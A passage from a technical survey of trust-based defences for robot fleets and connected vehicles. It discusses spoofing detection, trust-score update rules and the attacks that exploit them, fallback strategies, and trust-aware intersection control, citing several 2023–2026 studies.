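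In the simulation, every malicious robot could communicate with every honest one. The attackers either all reported the largest permitted value or reported values close to the honest robots' average and shifted it gradually. Averaged over 500 runs, the error in the agreed value shrank as the robots observed for longer before they started, even with 30 attackers and 15 honest robots. On the same network, the classical guarantee covers at most two attackers.

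The theorem guarantees only that the agreed value lies between the lowest and highest values that any robot, honest or malicious, held when the averaging began, so the agreed value may be wrong. Malicious robots can influence it until the others exclude them, and honest robots that wrongly exclude each other add to the error. A longer observation period reduces both effects exponentially, but a team that must avoid a collision in two seconds cannot wait that long.

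Like good priors, trust observations add information beyond the reports, but their usefulness depends on whether the attacker can influence them. If malicious robots can raise their average observation from 0.4 to 0.6, the running total grows in their favour, and more observations make the honest robots more certain that the malicious ones can be trusted.

Independence is also hard to achieve with radio, because a wall that distorts one message probably distorts the next. If conditions change only once a second, 230 observations taken at ten a second contain about as much information as 23 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 63%.

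### Looking for spoofing in a drone's motion

A drone with a false position estimate may fly oddly as it corrects its course. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026) describes how a team at East Texas A&M University looked for this pattern using only non-GPS data on the drone's movement. The team used public records of 96 real flights, 42 normal and 54 with controlled spoofing. The attacks sent either one fixed false location or false coordinates that changed over time. The team kept 22 whole flights out of training and used them for testing, so that no model could do well by memorizing the flights it was tested on.

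The best of the eight AI models compared were those pretrained on other time-series data. One of them, Chronos, scored 97.5% using only ten consecutive readings, on a measure that combines the share of abnormal sequences detected with the share of alerts that were correct.

A score of 97.5% can still mean many false alarms. If half of the test sequences were abnormal, the model caught 97.5% of them, and 97.5% of its alerts were correct, then it raised a false alarm on 2.5% of the normal sequences. A drone that ran the check once a second would have a false alarm about every 40 seconds of normal flight, although the software could wait for several alerts in a row before acting.

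The attacker cannot directly set the readings of the drone's motion sensors, so they are useful evidence. But the attacker does influence how the drone moves, and a false position that drifts slowly could lead it away in a smooth curve that looks like normal flight. The test used recorded flights with known attacks, so it doesn't show how the models would perform against a drift designed to evade them. The team's next step is to run the check during flight.

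### A taxi fleet with false positions

A robot's motion data and its record of completed work can both show that it is behaving strangely. Francos, Garces and colleagues (2026) combine evidence about a vehicle's location with evidence about its work in *Trust-Aware Sequential Decision Making and Rollout Planning for Resilient Multi-Robot Systems*. They simulated a fleet of self-driving taxis in central San Francisco, using a map with 1,026 intersections and passenger requests based on real taxi data. Each run covered two days in one-minute steps, and most results are averages over 100 runs.

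A central server assigns taxis to waiting passengers to keep total travel time low, and reassigns them as new requests arrive. A compromised taxi falsely reports that it is already at a passenger's location. The server assigns it the passenger and sends the nearest honest taxi elsewhere, but the compromised taxi never comes.

A taxi that falsely claims to be across the city is easy to detect, so the attackers limit the distance between their real and reported positions. The limit is either 0.1 or 0.5 of the map's diameter, which is the longest of the quickest routes between any two intersections. The attackers know all the requests and how the server assigns taxis, and they coordinate within this limit. They first target as many passengers as possible, then prefer passengers whom an honest taxi is about to reach, and finally choose the combination that falsifies their positions by the shortest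 distances.

Without a monitor, one such attacker destabilized a fleet of 35 honest taxis. Francos and colleagues count a fleet as stable if its long-run average cost stays finite, and the cost includes every request cancelled so far. A low but steady rate of cancellations therefore makes the fleet unstable by definition, even if nearly all passengers get a ride.

The first part of the monitor scores how reliable each taxi's reported location seems, using distributions fitted to real GPS spoofing data from aerial and ground vehicles. It averages each taxi's scores over 67 minutes and classifies the taxi as adversarial if the average is below 0.6729. Honest taxis average about 0.7629.

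The expected score falls in proportion to the false displacement. If the attacker stays within 0.1 of the diameter, it therefore falls by at most a tenth of the honest average, to no less than 0.687. This is above the threshold, so location evidence alone should almost never reveal the attack. If the attacker uses the larger limit, the expected score can fall by up to half the gap between the honest and spoofed averages, which may well be enough to reveal the attack.

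The second part tracks each taxi's performance with a Beta trust distribution that starts at Beta(1, 1). Each pickup adds 0.25 to the taxi's α. A penalty adds 0.25 to its β, and a taxi receives one when a request expires and it was the last taxi assigned, or when it should have reached a passenger but did not. The monitor classifies a taxi as adversarial once its mean trust is 0.1 or less and the distribution is narrow enough. A taxi that never picks anyone up reaches this point after 32 penalties, when its trust is Beta(1, 9).

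The server permanently removes a taxi if either part of the monitor classifies it as adversarial. It clears a taxi only if both parts agree. All other taxis remain suspects and keep working while the evidence accumulates.

The fleet can also plan with *rollout*. For each possible assignment, the server simulates the next 10 minutes or more under many random patterns of demand, then picks the assignment that performs best on average. The simulation assumes that every taxi follows its instructions. If a compromised taxi is still in the fleet, the simulation includes pickups that will never happen, and rollout can do worse than the simple assignment rule. Removing that taxi makes the simulation realistic again.

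With the location evidence, the monitor caught some attackers earlier, and with the performance evidence it eventually caught those whose false positions looked normal. Using both gave the lowest cost and left the fewest attackers in the fleet. The monitor removed few honest taxis in this comparison, and none when it used performance evidence alone. It also removed none in the main rollout experiments.

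Detection did not always restore the service. With 35 honest taxis and a 10-minute simulation, cancellations could keep building up even with the monitor running, because the fleet had too little spare capacity to clear the backlog from before detection. Lengthening the simulation to 20 minutes stabilized the service. With 49 honest taxis, one attacker and a 30-minute simulation, rollout had lower costs, fewer waiting passengers and fewer cancellations than the simple rule with the same monitor.

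Performance is harder to fake than a position, because the attacker has to carry real passengers to earn a good record. But a taxi could evade the monitor by serving some passengers and abandoning others. Mean trust stays above 0.1 as long as β is less than nine times α, so each genuine pickup offsets nine penalties, and the taxi could stay in the fleet indefinitely. Francos and colleagues did not test such attackers. They also note that congestion or a broken part could produce the same record as sabotage.

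The location score has a different weakness, because it needs a second, independent source for each taxi's position. The simulation used the true position as that source. On a real street, the server would have to get the position from redundant sensors or another trusted system, which an attacker could also target.

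## Attacks on the trust estimate, and acting on distrust

A compromised taxi that picks up some passengers and abandons others exploits the server's rule for computing trust, and an adaptive attacker can plan around any such rule.

In a simple example, each source starts with a trust score of Beta(1, 1) and sends ten reports a second. The software compares each report with the trust-weighted majority of the sources that can observe the same thing. Agreement adds 1 to α, and conflict adds 1 to β. The software trusts the source while the score's mean, α/(α + β), is above 0.5.

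### Earning trust before striking

An attacker *earns trust before striking* by sending true reports until trust is high and then sending false ones. After 50 true reports, which take five seconds, the source is at Beta(51, 1), with a mean of 0.98. Even if honest sources contradict every false report, its trust falls below 0.5 only at the 51st, about five seconds after the first.

The strategy mainly attacks premise 3, that a conflict can be traced to its source. If the only other witness is an honest newcomer with a trust of 0.5, the liar wins the weighted vote and the newcomer loses trust.

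The two standard replies are both part of MATE: extra weight for conflicts (*asymmetric updates*) and decay of old evidence (*forgetting*). Here conflicts count three times, and α and β shrink by 10% before each report:

| Update rule | Lies until trust falls below 0.5, after 50 true reports | True reports until trust rises above 0.5, after a new source's first 50 lies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple score | 51 | 51 |
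| Asymmetric | 17 | 151 |
| Forgetting | 7 | 7 |
| Both | 3 | 14 |

Forgetting old evidence shortens the attack the most, but it also lets a sensor that sends false data regain trust in under a second. Asymmetric updates make trust slow to recover, which is a serious drawback for a sensor that has just come out of a long tunnel.

### Alternating good and bad behaviour

An attacker who *alternates* sends lies until trust nears the threshold, then true reports until it recovers. This attacks premise 4, that discounting a source restores the estimate, because the discount never lasts. With forgetting alone, a source at 0.95 can send six lies in a row and still have a trust of 0.505. It then needs 22 true reports to return to 0.95, so the cycle can repeat every 2.8 seconds. Six frames can be enough for a single lying source to get a false object confirmed, as in the earlier tracking example.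 With both replies in use, the attacker can send only two lies in a row, in a cycle of 26 reports.

Much larger penalties are possible. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Resilient Control and Coordination of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe a roadside computer that scores each car approaching an intersection:

τ = R / (R + P + h)

R is the accumulated good evidence, P the accumulated bad evidence, and h a small constant. Both totals shrink by a factor γ at each step. A car earns 0.6 for each of four checks it passes. The penalty is 1,000 if other cars that should see the car do not report it, 100 for an inconsistent starting position, 50 for impossible motion, and 1 for breaking an intersection rule.

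If γ is 0.9, R cannot exceed 24, so a penalty of 1,000 cuts trust from nearly 1 to about 0.02. But forgetting also shrinks the penalty to 1.8 after 60 steps, by which time trust is back to about 0.93. A designer could add a permanent count of past collapses in trust, but a sensor with a loose connector produces the same record as an alternating attacker.

### Staying just below the threshold

Some attackers keep trust from falling far enough to matter by keeping each false report close to the truth or hiding a few false reports among many true ones. These attacks target the assumption that corrupted data eventually conflicts with something (premise 2), or at least that it does so often enough to lower trust significantly.

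Suppose a car reports 20 objects per frame, including one invented object, such as a pedestrian directly ahead, and the score treats each object as a separate report. After ten frames, the car's trust distribution is Beta(191, 11), which gives a trust of 0.95. Counting each conflict three times lowers this only to 0.86, and more frames of the same mixture barely change it.

An obvious defence is to give a single serious conflict more weight than an average would, but this also penalizes an honest agent more for one mistake about a hidden pedestrian. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tests a selective trust estimator against rare lies that follow good behaviour. In driving scenes with three to five agents, the attacker sends ten honest frames, then ten in which it hides or invents one to three objects. The trust histories restart for every test window, so the attacker has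 only ten frames to build a reputation. A car that lies after months of honest driving would be a harder test for any estimator that discounts old evidence slowly.

*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) considers attackers whose messages look normal in any single frame, so its defence compares frames. It shifts the regions that a car detected in the previous frame by their estimated motion, then measures how well they overlap with the regions in the current frame. This should expose a false object that flickers or jumps, but one that moves smoothly could pass. Hallyburton and Pajic include this attack in their threat model, with false objects that follow realistic, planned paths.

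Attackers can avoid crossing the threshold without knowing what it is. In the taxi study by Francos and colleagues, the attackers knew only that larger false displacements are easier to detect. Pickup records eventually exposed them, but this took time because the server had to wait until taxis failed to pick up passengers as expected.

### Making honest sources look deviant

*Colluding* sources report the same false data, so an honest source appears to be wrong. Suppose three colluders and two honest sensors observe the same spot. After ten frames, the colluders are at Beta(11, 1), a trust of 0.92, and the honest sensors are at Beta(1, 11), a trust of 0.08. The software has traced the conflict to the wrong sensors (premise 3).

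The colluders can then use this trust elsewhere. At another junction, their combined weight of 2.75 outvotes five honest newcomers, whose weights total 2.5. An attacker therefore needs a majority at only one place, for one second.

Asymmetric updates and forgetting do not help, because both lower trust in the honest sensors even faster. Accurate priors or outside evidence can reverse the result.

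Ahmad and colleagues use a stricter form of prior trust. Every car starts with a trust of 0, and when a check on one car depends on others, the computer multiplies the evidence by the trust of every other car involved. Newly invented cars therefore cannot lower a real car's trust, however many there are. But a single invented car among the witnesses reduces the evidence to zero, even when that evidence is against another invented car. Checks that need no witnesses, such as whether the reported motion is physically possible, still count.

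An attacker can also *provoke false distrust* by making a good sensor disagree with the rest. This again attacks tracing, but it may not require an insider. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes one such attack, TrustFlip. Specially designed objects create inconsistencies between vehicles, and the defence blames the honest vehicle the attacker has chosen. Trust in that vehicle falls until the others give its data less weight or exclude it, and they lose whatever it alone could see. Liu and Wang built real prototypes of the objects.

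This is hard to fix because a framed sensor and a lying one have the same record. Any update rule that distrusts lying sensors faster therefore also lets an attacker discredit honest ones faster. The counts for lies in the table of update rules also apply to provoked conflicts. A sensor with 50 good reports loses trust after 51 conflicts under the simple score, but after only three under the score with both replies.

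Liu and Wang propose TrustReflect, in which vehicles leave locally disputed regions out of the trust calculation. In their tests, it reduced the attack's success rate by between 35% and 100%, so in the weakest case the attack still succeeded about two-thirds as often as before. It probably also makes vehicles that simply report false objects harder to detect, because a false object creates a disputed region too, and leaving that region out removes the evidence against the vehicle that reported it.

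### What to do with a distrusted source

Since the score can be wrong about an honest source, the choice of response should depend on how much harm a mistake would do:

| Response | Harm if the cause was a passing fault | Harm if the cause is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Down-weight the source | Small, and the source can regain its influence | False data still moves the estimate |
| Flag it for another check | Delay and extra work | The attack continues until the check is complete |
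| Exclude it temporarily | Less redundancy for a while | The attacker can wait and strike again |
| Remove it permanently | The system loses a good source | None if the source is guilty, but a framed source never returns |

In the earlier example of rare attacks, a suspicious pattern appeared in 100 attacks and 2,000 benign anomalies. A rule that permanently removed every source showing the pattern would remove 20 honest sources for each compromised one. Excluding the sources briefly would affect just as many honest ones, but each mistake would do far less harm.

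Permanent removal can also reduce the number of compromised sensors the system can tolerate. Suppose five sensors measure the same quantity and an attacker controls two. The three uncompromised sensors outvote them. If the attacker makes two uncompromised sensors look faulty and the software removes them, the attacker controls two of the remaining three. Temporary exclusion has the same weakness while it lasts.

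Francos and colleagues chose permanent removal for its simplicity. Most of their experiments used 35 honest taxis, the smallest fleet that had kept the service stable, so losing even one by mistake could matter. They suggest milder alternatives for other systems, including quarantine, lower priority for new tasks, and readmission after further evidence. The defence in *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* is also graded, and a vehicle can be in a warm-up period, accepted, pending or blacklisted.

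Distrusting an object is different from distrusting the agent that reported it. Hallyburton and Pajic give distrusted agents less weight, but flag distrusted objects for investigation or remove them. For a moving car, removing an object is riskier than investigating it, because a distrusted pedestrian may be real. The car can slow down and look again while giving less weight to that agent's other reports.

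### Fallback and recovery

If a vehicle distrusts a sensor it needs, one option is to predict its position from a model of its own motion. The software runs the filter's prediction step and skips the correction from the distrusted sensor.

This works only briefly. If a car travelling at 30 m/s has a heading error of one degree, it drifts sideways at 0.52 m/s. With 0.9 metres of room on each side, it leaves its lane after 1.7 seconds. At 10 m/s it would have about 5 seconds.

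The prediction also needs an accurate starting point. If an attacker has shifted the estimate at 1 m/s for 30 seconds, predicting from the latest estimate preserves an error of 30 metres. The software should restart from a stored estimate that predates the attack and replay the wheel speeds recorded since. A constant encoder error of 0.01 m/s would then add only 30 centimetres along the road. But choosing that stored estimate requires knowing when the attack began, which a stealthy attack conceals.

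Another option, called a Simplex architecture, is to switch to a simpler controller that engineers have mathematically verified. A complex controller normally drives while a monitor checks whether the simple one could still keep the vehicle safe. The monitor must switch controllers before the vehicle reaches a state that the simple one can't safely handle.

A car that travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop, so the monitor might switch to braking when an obstacle is 45 metres away. This leaves room for a distance error of 5 metres. If an attacker makes the obstacle appear 15 metres farther away than it is, braking starts at 30 metres and the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. The proof about the controller was correct, but it assumed a limit on the sensor error, and the attack exceeded that limit.

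The last option is to stop. A slow delivery robot can usually stop where it is, but a car that stops in a motorway lane or on a railway crossing creates a new danger. A drone has to land, so it needs to know its height and what is below it. A safe stop therefore needs its own trustworthy sensors, preferably ones that an attack on the main system would not affect.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues find that defences in the control software, including recovery methods, apply to almost every kind of sensor attack. These defences work best against large or lasting deviations and much less well against subtle ones.

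### Attacks that aim for the fallback

If a system has a cautious fallback, an attacker can aim to trigger it. Suppose every car in a company's fleet stops when GNSS disagrees with its other position sources. A single spoofing transmitter could then stop all the company's cars in a district, even though each car followed its safety rule correctly. The stopped cars would block one another and any ambulance behind them.

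A crude signal that every detector catches works best for the attacker, who does not need to stay hidden or control the error precisely. Improving the detector therefore doesn't help.

A car could instead ignore GNSS, slow down, and continue with its cameras and LiDAR until it can leave the traffic lane. It would stop immediately only if the remaining sensors could no longer keep its position error within safe limits. However, the car has less redundancy while it keeps driving, which helps an attacker who can also corrupt one of the remaining sensors. Fleet operators can further limit the damage by not letting one car's alarm stop the others.

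Real objects can also make a planner too cautious. Zhang and colleagues describe research that systematically found places where an object makes a planner brake or detour unnecessarily. The sensors are right about the object, so no trust score would fall, and the planner itself has to be improved.

### Trust in the control of an intersection

Trust can also change how a vehicle moves, rather than decide whether to use a source. Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues (2024) extended their 2023 scheme to do this at an intersection without traffic lights, in *Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles Using Trust-Aware Robust Event-Triggered Control*. A roadside computer collects each car's position, speed and acceleration, sets the order of crossing, and tells each car which others it must avoid.

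A car at position x with speed v must keep a safe distance from the car ahead, at position x_p with speed v_p. The spare distance is

b = x_p − x − φv − Δ

where φ is a reaction time of 1.8 seconds and Δ a minimum gap of 3.78 metres. The car is safe while b is zero or more. Where two paths merge, a similar rule applies.

A *control barrier function* turns this rule into a limit on the car's present acceleration u. It lets b shrink only at a rate that falls to zero as b does. In the example that Ahmad and colleagues give, the permitted rate is also proportional to τ, the trust in the car ahead:

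rate of change of b ≥ −cτb

Here c is a positive constant. Since b changes at the rate v_p − v − φu, the limit on acceleration is

u ≤ (v_p − v + cτb) / φ

Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s with 20 metres to spare, and c is 0.1 per second. If the follower fully trusts the car ahead, it may accelerate at up to 1.1 m/s². At a trust of 0.5 the limit is 0.56 m/s², and at zero trust the follower may not accelerate at all.

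Trust also determines which cars a vehicle must avoid. Normally it must avoid only the car directly ahead. If that car's trust is below 0.9, the computer adds the next car ahead, and so on until it reaches a trusted one. A fake car therefore cannot hide a real one from the vehicles behind it.

To allow for false data and noise, the controller assumes the worst error within a bound ε. This reduces the spare distance by ε(2 + φ), or 1.9 metres if ε is 0.5. The software recalculates the command whenever a position, speed or trust value changes by more than a set amount, so each command must be safe for any smaller change.

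Ahmad and colleagues prove that a car that starts safe and always obeys these limits stays safe. They conclude that the scheme prevents collisions despite invented cars and stealthy changes to messages. The proof does not show that a suitable command always exists, and brakes have limits. It also relies on these assumptions:

- Nobody has compromised the roadside computer.
- The difference between a car's true and estimated state never exceeds ε.
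- An attacker can invent only a limited number of cars.
- Attackers avoid collisions that involve their own vehicles.

The limit on errors is the most doubtful assumption. Ahmad and colleagues justify it by equipping the cars with bad-data detectors, but a detector limits the residual, not the error, as in the earlier drift example. The proof therefore covers small falsifications in messages but not a slow GNSS attack. Ahmad and colleagues leave attacks on cameras, radar and LiDAR to future work. The assumption about collisions fails if the attacker has hijacked someone else's car and is willing to crash it.

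The 2023 proof also needs a penalty large enough to push a misbehaving car's trust below 0.9 in one step. With γ = 0.9, the penalty must exceed 2.7, but the penalty for breaking an intersection rule was 1, so trust would take two or three steps to fall below 0.9. The steps last milliseconds, so the delay should do little harm.

In simulations with 30 cars, the trust-aware controller cut average travel time by 17% to 20% compared with one that ignored trust. Trust cannot exceed 1, so multiplying by it cannot loosen the limit for a given c. The gain therefore presumably comes from a larger c, which lets trusted cars follow more closely than the cautious fixed rule did. In another simulation, with both invented cars and false data, the 2023 scheme allowed a collision that the 2024 scheme prevented.

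If real cars must yield to fake ones, an attacker can block the junction without causing a crash. Slow cars can also block it by accident. In the 2023 simulations, two to eight slow cars raised the average travel time to between 4.5 and about 5 minutes. Giving priority to the lanes without slow cars cut it to at most 74 seconds, and the computer did not have to determine whether a slow car was broken or malicious.

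If a car's trust stays below 0.9 and does not rise for 40 steps, the computer suspects it is fake and moves it back in the queue. A real car may pass the suspect only if its own camera sees nothing there, so a real car mistaken for a fake should be safe. The later journal version, *Safe and Secure Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* by Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, describes its trust framework as "immune to false positives". That can hold only while nobody manipulates the checks, and TrustFlip shows that an attacker can manipulate such checks in other systems.

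The camera rule is the more important safeguard, but its proof assumes that the camera always sees a real car. Ahmad and colleagues tested less reliable cameras by making the computer misidentify real cars as fake. As camera accuracy rose from 85% to 95%, the share of runs without a collision rose from 95% to 99.96%. These tests simulated only ordinary camera errors. An attacker who provokes distrust of a real car and also hides it from the camera behind it would defeat both safeguards.
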